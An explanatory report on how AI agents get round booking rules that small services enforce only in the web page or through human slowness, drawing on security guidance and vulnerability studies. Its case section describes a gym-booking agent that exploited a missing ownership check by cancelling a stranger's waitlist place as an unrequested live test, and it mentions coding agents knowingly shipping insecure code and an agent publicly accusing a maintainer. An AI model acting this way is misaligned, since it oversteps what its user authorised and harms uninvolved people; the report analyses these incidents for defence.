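# AI agents and small online services whose rules depend on human effort

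## How booking rules come to depend on human effort

Online booking systems let customers reserve a class, an appointment or a table without speaking to anyone. Airlines and large ticket sellers have engineers to look after their systems, but most gyms, clinics, venues and shops have none and use software that someone else wrote. They belong to the long tail, the very many small services that each have few users and little or no security staff. Their systems have rules about who may book, when, and on what terms. The software enforces some of these rules by rejecting any request that breaks them. Other rules hold because customers use the page as it appears, act slowly, and rarely bother to take everything the terms allow.

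AI agents remove much of that human restraint. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions, such as making a booking. It can act in fractions of a second, keep trying all night, and in some cases send requests to the service without using the web page. One reported incident involving an agent at a small service happened at a gym in Melbourne, and the rules for booking an exercise class are a good example of the kind that agents affect.

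A studio class might have 20 places, with bookings opening seven days ahead. Each member may book one place and can cancel for free until 12 hours before the class starts.

### From the page to the database

When a member opens the studio's page to book Tuesday's class, the page's code runs on her phone, the client, and displays the timetable and a button. Pressing the button sends a message to the service's computers, the server, identifying her, the class and the action. The message goes through the API, the interface that programs, including the page, use to send requests to the service. Application code on the server accepts or refuses the request. If it accepts, it writes a record to the database and the page shows a confirmation. The server receives only the message, which can look the same whether it came from the page or from another program.

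A developer can therefore put a rule in the front end, the application or the database, the three places described in *Leveraging Application Data Constraints to Optimize Database-Backed Web Applications* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A front-end rule runs on the user's device, so the page can reject a password that is too short before anything reaches the server. An application rule runs on the server before the application saves a record. With a database rule, the database itself rejects any record that breaks the rule. The paper's main example, which is close to the studio's one-place rule, comes from Redmine, a project management program in which a user can join a given project only once. The application code checks for an existing membership before it saves a new one, but the database has no such rule. According to the paper, developers often prefer to put rules in the application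 because they can write more complicated logic there and attach a clear error message. When the database rejects a record, the user tends to see a cryptic error and lose what they entered in the form.

For the studio, the choices look like this.

| Rule | Where the service can check it | What human slowness contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 places | Application code can count bookings; the database can refuse a 21st | Few requests arrive at the same instant, so a careless count seldom overfills the class |
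| Opens seven days ahead | The page can hide the button; application code can compare the request with the server's clock | People wait for the button, then arrive over minutes |
| One place per member | The page can hide the button after a booking; application code can look for an earlier booking; the database can refuse a duplicate | A second attempt takes deliberate effort |
| Free cancellation until 12 hours before | The page can remove the cancel button; application code can check the clock and whose booking it is | Booking and remembering to cancel are chores, so people mostly book what they expect to attend |

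Even the count of 20 needs some care. The booking vendor BookThatApp describes a product with two places left. One shopper selects both, but another selects one and adds it to the basket first. If the software has not set that place aside when the slower shopper adds both to the basket, it sells three places when only two are available. Booking software usually prevents this with a hold, which takes the place out of stock while the customer pays.

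Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the application and the database held more than 99% of the rules, which suggests that developers rarely leave a rule on the page alone. This may not be true of booking rules on small services. The paper's own tests covered 14 popular open-source applications, which are very different from a small booking vendor's product. The tests also concerned rules about stored data, such as a value's length, format or uniqueness. "No booking before Tuesday at seven" is a rule about when someone may act, and it fits none of the seven patterns that the paper's tool looked for.

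### Rules that exist only on the page

Suppose the studio's software enforces the seven-day limit only by hiding the button. This is a client-side rule, meaning that the page or app on the user's device applies the limit and the service's own computers do not check it. A studio that relies on such a rule assumes that users can do only what the page offers.

Security engineers have long rejected that assumption. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes relying on the client to protect the server as a fundamental design flaw, because whoever controls the client can change it. It recommends server-side enforcement, which means repeating the page's security checks on the service's own computers for every request, whatever program sent it. It still considers the page's checks useful because they give users quick feedback on mistakes and save the server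 a little work, and because a request that the page should have blocked may reveal an attack. At the studio, a booking request sent eight days ahead did not come from the page working normally, but once members have agents, the operator can no longer assume that someone meant harm.

Failing to check whose booking a request concerns is more serious than failing to check the opening time, which lets a member get her own place early. If the studio's server checks the 12-hour deadline but not whether the booking belongs to the person cancelling it, one member can give up another member's place. This is an example of broken access control, a flaw that lets one user see or change what only another user or the operator should be able to. Cornucopia's *Broken Access Controls*, which reproduces guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security standards, lists viewing or editing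 someone else's account among its examples and adds that access control works only in trusted server-side code. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* reports that broken access control ranks first in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of the main risks to web applications.

The opening-time rule is harder for outsiders to audit because it is specific to the studio. O'Reilly's *Business Logic Vulnerabilities* distinguishes an application's general logic, such as displaying an image, from rules that belong to one business, such as letting a passenger cancel only more than 24 hours ahead. Any competent tester knows that strangers should not edit each other's accounts, but can't tell from outside the studio whether its window is meant to be seven days or eight.

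### Rules that work only at human speed

If the studio moves every check to the server, the window opens exactly seven days ahead, the count never passes 20, and no member gets two places. Sixty members want the class, and the studio fills it first come, first served. When all sixty book by hand, the order depends on who remembered, who was free at that hour and who was quick. If ten of them use agents, those ten will usually get in. The server still enforces every rule as written, but the studio has lost human pacing, the reliance on people being slow, few or easily tired to keep use of a service within bounds.

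OWASP's 2023 list of API risks includes this general problem under the name "unrestricted access to sensitive business flows", and one of its examples is an attacker who reserves every available time slot. The security vendor ThreatX's *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* (2024) quotes the entry and points out that it describes no specific bug in the code. The booking flow works, but using it too much causes harm. The studio has to decide how much is too much, because the answer varies between businesses and a developer cannot settle it by fixing code.

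Some security guidance goes further and requires human pacing. Cornucopia's *Business Logic Security* reproduces part of version 4 of an OWASP standard under which an application should accept a sequence of steps only if they take "realistic human time". The standard makes this mandatory at all three of its levels, alongside limits on what each user may do. The per-user limit would cover the one-place rule. The speed test is a poorer fit, because the speed of a request doesn't show whether the member was entitled to make it. The test would turn away a paying member whose agent books one place honestly but quickly. ThreatX warns that automated attacks can imitate human behaviour, so the test may also miss the traffic it was meant to stop.

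### Terms that few people use to the full

Free cancellation gives the member an option in the financial sense, the right to a place without any obligation to use it. The studio charges nothing for this option, but it takes the member some effort, because she has to make the booking, keep it in mind and remember to cancel.

The effort of booking discourages a member from reserving places she is unlikely to use. Let *p* be the chance that she will want to attend, *v* the value to her of having a place secured, and *c* the bother of booking, with *v* and *c* both in dollars. She gains by booking whenever *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. If the place is worth $10 to her and the bother $2, she books when she thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance of going. If an agent cuts the bother to five cents, the threshold drops to one in two hundred, and it makes sense to hold a place in nearly every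 class that week. The one-place rule does not stop her, because it limits places within a class and not the number of classes. Suppose 20 members each hold a place that they have a one-in-ten chance of using. The booking page shows the class as full, but on average two people turn up, unless others book the cancelled places in the last 12 hours.

*Free Cancellation Was Built for Humans* (2026), by the advisory firm Trusted Agents, makes this argument about hotels. A travel agent program told to save money would book early, keep looking, rebook when it found something better and cancel the weaker booking at the last moment. People do a little of this too, but they get tired and busy, worry that they will forget to cancel, and feel awkward about gaming the system. Trusted Agents cites a study, *Cancel, rebook, save*, which covered 2,223,024 reservations at 628 Portuguese properties from 2022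 to 2024. An estimated 0.94% of the reservations, or roughly 21,000, were rebookings, and they displaced about €1.24 million in gross revenue, or about €59 each. This is decent evidence that people leave most of the option unused, at least in hotels. The claim that agents will "industrialise" the habit is still a prediction, and it comes from a firm that sells advice on the subject.

A hold at checkout is a smaller version of the same option. Cal.com's *Reserve a slot*, the documentation for a widely available booking API, describes a request that holds a slot for five minutes by default, though authenticated users can choose another duration. Sesami's *Reservation Period* describes a setting that lets a shop turn holds off or make them last from five minutes to an hour. These settings give customers a reasonable amount of time to find a bank card. But a timer limits only the length of each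 hold, so another rule has to limit how many holds a customer can make. Waitlists have the same weakness. Joining one takes almost no effort, and how fast the list moves depends on how often people miss messages or have since made other plans.

Security writers know the hostile form of this well. OWASP's *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory* defines it as using up stock without completing the purchase. The stock can be restaurant tables, availability slots or even positions in a queue. Barracuda (2023) repeats an OWASP example in which someone books 90% of the seats on a flight with free cancellation, then cancels them all just before departure. Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues, at the travel-technology company Amadeus, use data from real attacks to argue that traditional anti-bot defences do not work against this kind of stock-holding. All three sources describe an attacker, but twenty members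 with cautious agents could empty the studio's class even if none of them were attackers.

### Why small services share their weaknesses

This can happen even when the studio owner is careful. She chose software that someone else wrote, typed in "20" and "seven days", and tried the page on her phone. That test could not show her whether the server enforced the limits or only the page did, because the button was missing in both cases. The two kinds of limit also behave identically for years with human customers, so neither the owner nor the vendor has much reason to spend money finding out which kind they have.

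Shared booking software makes good sense for a business of this size, but it also means that a few design decisions govern many venues. The studio can choose a ten-minute hold from Sesami's menu, but it cannot add a server check that the vendor left out. If the vendor's code doesn't check the opening time, every venue that relies on that code has the same gap, whatever its owner entered in the settings.

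Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined Easy!Appointments in its work on using AI to detect broken access control at the level of individual records. Easy!Appointments is a free open-source scheduling program that businesses can connect to their own websites and calendars. The group had also disclosed a flaw of this class in Grafana, an open-source project with more than 20 million users, so even popular software open to outside scrutiny can contain such mistakes. When a vendor runs shared booking software on its own computers, it can fix a flaw for every venue at once. When each business installs its own copy, the fix reaches only those that update, and a clinic with no technical staff may not know that an update exists.

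### What an agent adds to older automation

These services have had automated visitors before. A crawler goes from page to page and copies what it finds, usually for a search engine or a data collection, so it reads the timetable but doesn't book classes. An ordinary script can book a class, but it follows fixed steps that a programmer wrote for one site, and it tends to fail when the site changes. Hardly anyone wanted a place in a Tuesday class enough to learn how the service worked, write a script and keep it running.

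An AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language, such as "get me into the Tuesday class", and works out the steps itself. Some agents operate the page much as a person would. The button is hidden from them too, so the client-side rule still limits them, but human pacing and the bother of cancelling do not. An agent that sends requests to the API can get past all three limits. Customers once needed technical skill to use the API, but the agent now supplies it.

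An agent can also get around a booking rule without the member intending it. The member with a script knew that she was bypassing the page, but the member with an agent may not know how it made the booking, or even that there was a seven-day rule. Trusted Agents makes a similar point about commerce: agents will find the loopholes "not because they're malicious" but because customers asked for low prices and flexibility. Defences that look for bad actors are therefore poorly suited to agents, as are defences that rely on workarounds being rare, because ordinary customers will use agents too.

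### Friction as a limit

Legal scholars described this pattern well before language models. In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), Harry Surden argued that law protects only part of what people think of as their privacy. Much of the rest depends on what he called latent structural constraints, which exist when the state of technology makes some conduct too laborious to become widespread. His example is the personal information in court files. Anyone could read a public file, but they had to go to the records office, ask a clerk for it and search through thousands of pages. Once courts put searchable records online, that protection disappeared, although no legislature had repealed anything. Surden thinks such losses tend to be sudden, and that policymakers overlook them because nobody examines a constraint while it works.

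The studio's generous cancellation terms fit this account closely, because they depend on members' forgetfulness, which nobody designed as a safeguard. The client-side rule is harder to classify. Surden contrasts latent constraints with deliberate barriers such as fences, and treats the rules inside a computer system as practically impossible to break. MITRE's principle shows that this is true of rules enforced on the server but not of rules that exist only on the page. A page-only rule looks like a barrier to the studio owner, but it is a latent constraint, because people are held back by the trouble of going around it.

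Surden notes that structural constraints such as friction block harmless conduct as well as harmful conduct. The studio's opening rush kept hoarders in check, but it also shut out the nurse who was on shift at seven in the morning. An agent that books her one place does the studio no harm. Surden therefore advises policymakers to aim a replacement rule at the unwanted conduct, without recreating the entire old obstacle.

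*Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) proposes deliberate delays, which designers can tune, as a way to restore quite closely a difficulty that technology has removed. It describes systems that solve a basic problem less efficiently than they could in order to solve a related problem involving human values. The stock exchange IEX sends all trading messages through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds, to protect slower traders from faster ones. The iPhone of that time allowed four wrong passcodes without penalty, then imposed waits that rose from one minute to an hour by the ninth.

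They agree with the security engineers on one requirement, that the delay be unavoidable. Every message to IEX has to pass through the coil. A waiting period that runs only in the studio's web page would be another client-side rule that an agent could bypass.

Whether added friction would help the studio depends on the rule. The passcode delays work because an owner needs a few guesses and a thief needs many. Similarly, a charge or waiting period that grows with each cancellation in a month would fall mainly on frequent cancellers and barely affect a member who falls ill once. An equal delay for everyone would not help with the opening rush, because a member and an agent each need only one successful request and would stay in the same order. The studio would have to stop rewarding speed, for instance through batch allocation, which collects requests over a period and then draws lots among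 them.

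## Case reports of agents at small services

The gym in Melbourne appears to have had two of the same weaknesses as the invented studio. Its booking software accepted reservations further ahead than the gym's rules allowed, and it let one member cancel another member's place. Andrew Bird's agent exploited both. Men's Fitness describes Bird as head of AI at Affinda, an Australian technology company. He was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use tools, visit websites and act on its user's behalf. *Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, gives the date as 30 April 2026. The press reported the story that August.

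### What the agent did

*When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* explains that Bird built an agent to book popular gym classes, which filled quickly, because he was tired of refreshing the page. The agent booked classes and also found that it could reserve them months outside the intended window. The published accounts do not describe the server's code, but a server that compared the class date with its own clock would have refused those requests. The window was therefore in effect a client-side rule, at least for the kind of request the agent sent.

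*Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* (Jungco, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the API did not check whose reservation a user was cancelling, a case of broken access control. It added that it had successfully tested this on the person in first place. That person lost their place, and Bird moved up to third.

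Bird asked the agent to reverse the change, and it answered that it could not add the person back. Jungco also relays a report that the agent acknowledged it should have used a dry run, which changes nothing, instead of a live request. Conduction, a software vendor, says on its blog that the gym's system properly checked permissions when someone created or joined a booking but not when someone cancelled one. If that is right, the undo failed because the agent needed permission to add the person back, though it had not needed permission to remove them.

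Bird then had the agent write to the company that supplies the gym's software. According to his post, the email explained the flaw, suggested fixes and compared the operations that lacked a check with others that had one, which fits Conduction's description. Bird adds, "I had to tell it to write that email." Jungco reports that the software company declined to discuss specific security matters and that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. Conduction notes that the reporting does not establish whether anyone fixed the flaw.

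### Where the accounts differ

Reed (2026), in *Andrew Bird’s OpenClaw Booking Hack Reached No. 1 Waitlist Spot*, says Bird finished first in the queue. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Reed mentions one cancelled reservation, which would have moved Bird from fourth to third. PBS also reports that he moved up one spot. Reed most likely confused the place the agent emptied with the place Bird received.

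The accounts also disagree on how far ahead the agent could book. Bird's post and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) put it at months, while Jungco and PBS put it at several weeks. The difference hardly matters for the flaw, because a server that accepts a booking weeks too early is not enforcing the booking window. PBS dates Bird's request to August, which seems to be the month of the news coverage rather than the booking.

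The disagreement over what Bird asked for is harder to settle. Jungco reports that he asked whether the agent could move him up, while Axios reports that he asked it to do so and the agent "went further". Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, stresses that he never asked it to remove anyone. The agent could have answered a question about what was possible without changing the queue, but it could not have followed an instruction to move him up that way. The exact wording would help show whether the agent misread a question as an order or chose a bad way of carrying out an order.

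In both versions Bird wanted to get ahead of people who had joined the list before him, so the request was not entirely innocent, but there were harmless ways to respond to it. A receptionist would probably have told him that places were given out in list order, or offered to ring if more came up. He doesn't suggest that the agent cancel someone's place in any of the accounts, and in Jungco's he asks for the cancellation to be reversed once he learns of it. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for cyber security advice, similarly describes the removal as achieving the task he requested in an unintended way that he had not explicitly approved (ASD 2026). *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, less carefully describes the AI system as "used and misused",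 which could suggest that Bird set out to exploit the flaw.

### How far to trust the story

In his own post, Bird wrote that the agent could cancel other members' reservations and bump them off the waitlist, but he did not mention his question about the queue or anyone losing a place. The removal, which is the most serious part of the story, comes from later press coverage. He may have left it out of a post on his employer's website because it was embarrassing, or the story may have become more definite in the retelling. He has reportedly since taken the post down.

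Many articles describe the incident, but they draw on very few independent sources. The AI Incident Database's entry is based on two reports, Bird's post and one news story, and most of the other coverage relies on that same news story. The OECD entry also summarizes press reports, so it does not make the incident any more certain. Jungco's article includes nothing from the displaced member. The obvious check would be to compare the agent's log with the server's record of cancellations.

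Some readers doubted the story. The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, treated it as a real instance of something he had previously presented as hypothetical, but one commenter under his post replied that it came from someone with a financial interest in overselling AI. Bird works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and his post used the gym story to argue that agents are powerful and worth having. But a story in which his own agent harms a stranger is an odd way to promote AI, and it exposes him to awkward questions about responsibility.

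Bird's account of what the agent did is plausible. Missing ownership checks are a common flaw, and ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) reports that the security company Aikido later saw similar behaviour from the same model in a test copy of the booking system. This evidence doesn't confirm his account, and the details that depend on his memory, such as how he phrased the question, are less certain.

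### An old bug or a new risk

On one reading, the gym had an ordinary bug and the AI was incidental. The server failed to check who owned a reservation, and a member with a little programming skill could have exploited this with a script years earlier. The fix is to add that check on the server. Requiring a login would not have been enough, because the agent was presumably using Bird's valid account. *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (Gupta, 2026), written for small-business owners, presents this as a gap that many small businesses share. That may well be true, but a single case is not enough evidence for it.

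On the other reading, the change is in who finds such bugs. According to Conduction's blog, "A human attacker might never have found it." Few people would look for a flaw just to get into a gym class, but Bird's agent found one while running an errand. Bill Simpson-Young, head of the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety organisation, made both points in comments that Jungco reports, saying that more autonomy gives agents more chances to choose methods their users did not expect, and that the software they meet already has security gaps.

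A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a gym has 2,000 members, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of testing whether the server checks cancellations. On average, somebody finds the flaw once every five years. If 100 members instead use agents, and each agent has a one-in-50 chance per year of coming across the flaw, the gym can expect two discoveries a year. In the first case, the vendor could leave the same bug unfixed for years before anyone found it. How close real services are to the second case depends on how many members use agents and how often those agents look for flaws, and neither figure is known from the Melbourne incident.

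If the account is right, the agent also chose the experiment itself and ran it on a real person's place, which an ordinary booking script would have done only on its author's instructions. A careful human tester would have used two accounts of their own. This part of the incident is the best support for the second reading, because it required a program that could invent a step nobody had asked for.

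An ordinary member's agent might not have got so far. Bird leads AI work at a technology company, had been experimenting with OpenClaw, and built the bot himself. He also gave a capable agent broad permission before asking it about the queue, while a member who asks a mainstream assistant for a Tuesday class may be using something more restricted. Bird did not set out to find a security flaw, so the case shows that a user can find one unintentionally, but not that a user without expertise could.

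ASD linked the removal to "specification gaming", in which a system meets a goal by a shortcut that conflicts with what its user meant. It advised people to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to review their actions, particularly where other users might be affected. In the Melbourne case, a prompt asking Bird to approve the cancellation would probably have saved the stranger's place, provided that it made clear whose reservation would be cancelled. ASD also told organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale, and advised those that develop software to test it in ways suited to their size and risk. A gym that rents its booking system can do little with that advice except pass it on to the vendor.

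Schneier concluded more broadly that AI will find and exploit any vulnerability there is, but one incident cannot support so general a claim. A reader of his blog raised a more specific worry about home-made websites, giving the example of a family friend with no software background who was building his own site to manage rentals of his holiday home and avoid the big operators' fees. The reader expected such sites to spread and to go without security updates. If so, the number of services with missing checks could grow just as agents get better at finding those gaps.

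### Independent shops and Amazon's "Buy for Me"

Few other public cases involve an outside agent and a small service. The best documented involves Amazon's AI agent and other companies' online shops. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026) describes two connected features. "Shop Direct" shows Amazon's customers products from other brands' websites. Some of those products have a "Buy for Me" button, which tells an AI agent to buy the item from the brand's site using the payment and delivery details the customer has already given Amazon. Amazon says the products appear in a separate section of the search results labeled "Shop brand sites directly".

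According to GeekWire, Amazon takes product and price information from each brand's public website and reserves the right to modify it. The number of products available through "Buy for Me" had grown from 65,000 to more than 500,000 by November 2025. Many shop owners did not know they were taking part. Modern Retail (2026) spoke to five merchants who objected to Amazon listing their products without permission. One of them, Amanda Stewart of the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids, found 4,000 of her products there and had received around 16 orders through the feature since November, according to The Decoder.

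The complaints were mostly about errors and loss of control rather than the number of orders. Sixteen is not many, and some owners might welcome them. Value Added Resource's *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* reproduces a post in which a small brand objected to AI-made images, described incorrect orders and customer complaints, and said it could neither tell which orders had come through Amazon nor opt out. Amazon told Modern Retail that businesses could opt out by email at any time and that it removed them promptly. Both statements could be sincere, since an owner who never agreed to join has no particular reason to know the email address. Amazon also reported positive feedback and said the programmes helped businesses reach new customers.

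The scale of the discontent is uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy* reports that over 180 small businesses found their products listed without consent. The figure seems to come from a survey by Bobo Design Studio, which received 180 responses from affected vendors, according to AI CERTS's *Amazon Agent Backlash Sparks Consent, Pricing, Trust Debates*. Businesses with a grievance had the most reason to answer, so the survey shows that the complaint was widespread but not what share of listed shops shared it. Gehan and McLaughlin interpret the protests as a sign that Amazon was pulling ahead, because its shopping agent had become common enough to encroach on other retailers.

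Amazon's agent bought goods that the shops were offering to the public, and nothing in these reports suggests that it bypassed a security check. Owners had assumed, without ever needing to write it down, that nobody would copy thousands of listings from a small shop and send buyers to it through a catalogue the owner had not seen. This is a good example of Surden's latent constraints, because anyone could have done it by hand but the work would rarely have been worth it. Server-side enforcement would not help these shops much, since each order may be valid. They would need a way to recognise the agent and turn it away. Amazon apparently wants similar control over its own marketplace, since in November 2025 it sued the start-up Perplexity to stop an AI browser agent from making purchases there.

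### What the incident databases can add

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University included both cases in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a wider study of what goes wrong between people and agents. The study sorts 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure. The team started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, copied on 17 June 2026. They searched these for 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They checked each candidate against its linked reports and dropped 255 in which no real agent was involved, no actual failure or harm occurred, or the trouble did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

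Two of the researchers drafted categories from 200 random incidents and revised them over more than sixteen rounds. They also recorded how much each agent did on its own. In low-autonomy cases a person took part in each contribution the agent made, while in high-autonomy cases the agent led and the person delegated, approved or watched. To test the scheme, both researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure and 0.95 for autonomy, which is good for judgements of this sort.

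The largest category was "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. The researchers assigned it to 261 of the 695 incidents, 170 at low autonomy and 91 at high, or about 38% of the incidents at each level. The category is much broader than the Melbourne case would suggest, so the 261 incidents should not be read as a count of agents breaking into systems or ignoring a service's rules. It includes an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought a dozen eggs for about $31 when a journalist had asked it only to find cheap ones.

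Wang and colleagues discuss the gym under a different heading, "no effective repair", which covers 42 incidents. They say that the harm fell on someone with no connection to the agent or its user, and that the agent could not undo it. A place in a queue is hard to give back once the queue has moved. They use the Amazon listings to illustrate "unclear provenance", because shoppers saw what looked like a merchant's own listing when no merchant had made or seen it. These are the only two cases the paper discusses in which an outside agent's actions affected a small business or its customers. In the closest other case, a volunteer who maintains open-source software rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent published a post accusing him of discrimination.

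The gym case may not be among the 695, because the researchers copied the databases in June, the press reported the removal in August, and Bird's earlier post does not mention it. The researchers may have added the example while writing the paper. Whether it was counted makes no real difference to the totals, but incident databases depend on what somebody has chosen to publish. If Bird had said nothing, the removed member would probably have assumed there was a glitch, and the gym might not have noticed.

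Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, about a quarter of the true total in the two databases. This estimate covers only incidents recorded in the databases. The researchers warn that public records probably favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and rarely include failures nobody noticed. They therefore do not treat their counts as estimates of how often agents fail in use.

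Calculating a rate would require a denominator, such as the number of bookings that agents make or the number of services that agents have tried to use, and the databases record neither. They also don't record how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anything required it to ask first. In the Melbourne case, those details would largely show how much of the removal was Bird's idea. Finding the share of booking services with the same missing check would require examining their software.

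## Code studies and security tests of missing enforcement

Incident reports cannot show how many services are missing the same check as the gym, but several research teams have looked for similar gaps by reading applications' code or testing their servers. The share of applications in which they found flaws ranges from under 4% to 64%. The teams chose very different applications, put different amounts of effort into the search and defined flaws differently, so these figures need interpretation before they can be applied to a booking system.

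### Applications written by AI on request

The highest figure comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). In vibe coding, a user describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent writes nearly all of it. An owner with no technical staff, like the family friend with the holiday home whom Schneier's reader worried about, can now get a booking page this way.

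The team searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for traces of two popular AI coding tools, Claude Code and Lovable. They kept only projects in which AI had written the first version, at least 90% of the later changes, and at least 90% of the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, 96% of them web applications. The team found 984 of the web applications live on the internet and picked 200 of those at random.

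Four AI audits of each application's code produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidate flaws, and an automated check of whether each could be exploited reduced these to 1,287. Two researchers then independently reviewed every remaining candidate and counted only those that both judged exploitable, which left 1,186 flaws. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and 128 (64%) had broken access control, the class that includes the gym's unchecked cancellations.

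The count seems reliable for these 200 applications. Two security researchers from outside the project audited 20 applications without seeing the team's reports, and found nothing that the team had missed. The 64% has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way. It is less certain that the 200 resemble the software that gyms and clinics use. All of them are open-source, and half the applications in the wider collection had their first and last recorded changes within about eight days of each other. A working link also doesn't show that an application has any customers. A simple booking page would probably have fewer flaws than the average project in the sample, because the 15 smallest applications had about two each and the 24 largest had about twelve.

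The 64% also includes any failure to check who may do what, even where the page displayed no limit. Of the 339 access-control flaws, 261 were in server code, where the missing check should have been. However, a server that ignored a seven-day booking window might not count, because that rule concerns when a member may book, not whose booking it is.

Deng and colleagues traced 658 of the flaws, more than half, to what they call hidden security rules. These are requirements that the user never stated and that can be missing without visibly breaking anything, such as repeating a check on the server. An AI agent that builds the studio's page may leave out such a requirement because the page works without it and the owner didn't ask for it.

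The phrasing of a request seems to strongly affect whether the agent writes insecure code. The team took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked a coding agent for the same feature again. With a short, non-expert request, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the result should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%. Detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the specification more literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. Across all versions of the experiment, the flaw returned in 434 runs, and in 90 of those the agent had recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code. The 64% therefore applies to particular tools and habits, and it could change quickly as either improves.

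### Why OWASP's rate is so much lower

OWASP's 2025 application-level rate for broken access control is 3.74%, about a seventeenth of the rate Deng and colleagues found. They list OWASP's figures beside their own but warn against comparing the two directly, because the data sets differ in scope and in how people found the flaws.

All ten OWASP categories are more common in the vibe-coded sample, by factors of roughly 2 to 18. For injection, in which a program treats a user's input as a command, the rates are 54% and 3.08%, almost the same ratio as for access control. Access control therefore doesn't stand out, as it would if AI tools were unusually bad at it and otherwise normal. The gap may exist because the vibe-coded applications are worse all round. A team that runs four audits on each application and reviews the results by hand also probably finds much more than routine testing does.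 Standard scanning tools are especially poor at finding missing ownership checks, and applications with undetected flaws are counted as clean.

Some of the gap may come from averaging. A category such as broken access control covers many separate weaknesses, and their average rate is much lower than the share of applications with at least one. If 40 independent weaknesses each affected 3% of applications, about 70% of applications would have at least one. If OWASP calculated its 3.74% this way, the two figures could describe fairly similar software.

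OWASP's ranking does not measure frequency either. Broken access control comes first in the 2025 list but fourth by rate, behind software supply chain failures at 5.72% and two other categories. For an established booking vendor with paid engineers, 64% is probably too high, and 3.74% is probably too low unless the tests behind it were much better than standard tools at finding missing ownership checks.

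### Mobile apps and the servers behind them

*Mobile Application Web API Reconnaissance* (Mendoza and Gu, 2018), an older study, came closer to testing whether servers enforce the limits set on the page. It covered 10,000 popular free Android apps, 1,000 from each of ten categories in Google's store. The researchers' software worked out from each app's code which inputs the app would refuse to send, and flagged the app if its server might accept them anyway. The researchers then sent test requests to the servers behind 1,000 of the flagged apps.

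They define a mismatch as any input that the app rejects but the server accepts. The reverse case is harmless, because a server often has good reason to be stricter than the app. For example, only the server can tell whether a username is already taken.

The software flagged 4,562 apps, or 46%, which Mendoza and Gu called potentially vulnerable. *Security Smells Pervade Mobile App Servers* (Gadient, Tarnutzer and colleagues, 2021) later gave this as the share of apps with inconsistencies that attackers could exploit, a slightly stronger claim. Mendoza and Gu tested 1,000 of the flagged apps and confirmed a mismatch in 926. The tests were spread unevenly across categories, covering 303 of the 734 flagged apps in "Tools" but only 15 of the 398 in "Lifestyle". Applying each category's confirmation rate to all its flagged apps gives about 4,090 apps, or 41% of the 10,000. The true figure could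 be higher, since the researchers did not estimate how many mismatches the software missed.

Some mismatches between an app's rules and its server's rules pose no security problem. One fitness app's server accepted longer passwords than the app did, which could only harm the user, by locking them out. A more serious case involved a shopping toolkit used by thousands of apps and online stores. The app refused certain order quantities, but the server accepted them because it used the same function to process returns, and nobody had limited the looser rule to returns. The toolkit's developer fixed the problem in a new release, but apps built on the old version stayed in use.

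Travel is the closest of the ten app categories to booking. The software flagged 224 of the 1,000 travel apps, about half the overall rate, and the researchers confirmed 85 of the 86 they tested. These apps are now at least eight years old, and the checks mostly concern the form of an input, such as its length or type, which can be valid even when a booking is made too early.

*Characterizing Improper Input Validation Vulnerabilities of Mobile Crowdsourcing Services* (Khan, Woszczyk and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes range checks, which test whether a value is possible, from semantic checks, which test whether it makes sense in context. A range check would accept a booking for a class three months away because the date is possible, and only a check that includes the studio's own rule would stop it. The team tested ten prominent services that collect information from people's phones, such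 as exercise records, shop prices and reports of crime. Eight of them accepted input that they should have refused, including runs at ten times the speed of a jet airliner. The ten services were hand-picked, so the result can't be used to estimate what percentage of services lack checks, but it does show that the problem is not confined to tiny businesses. People disagree about whether a missing check is a flaw, and one of the companies replied that it could see no security impact on its customers.

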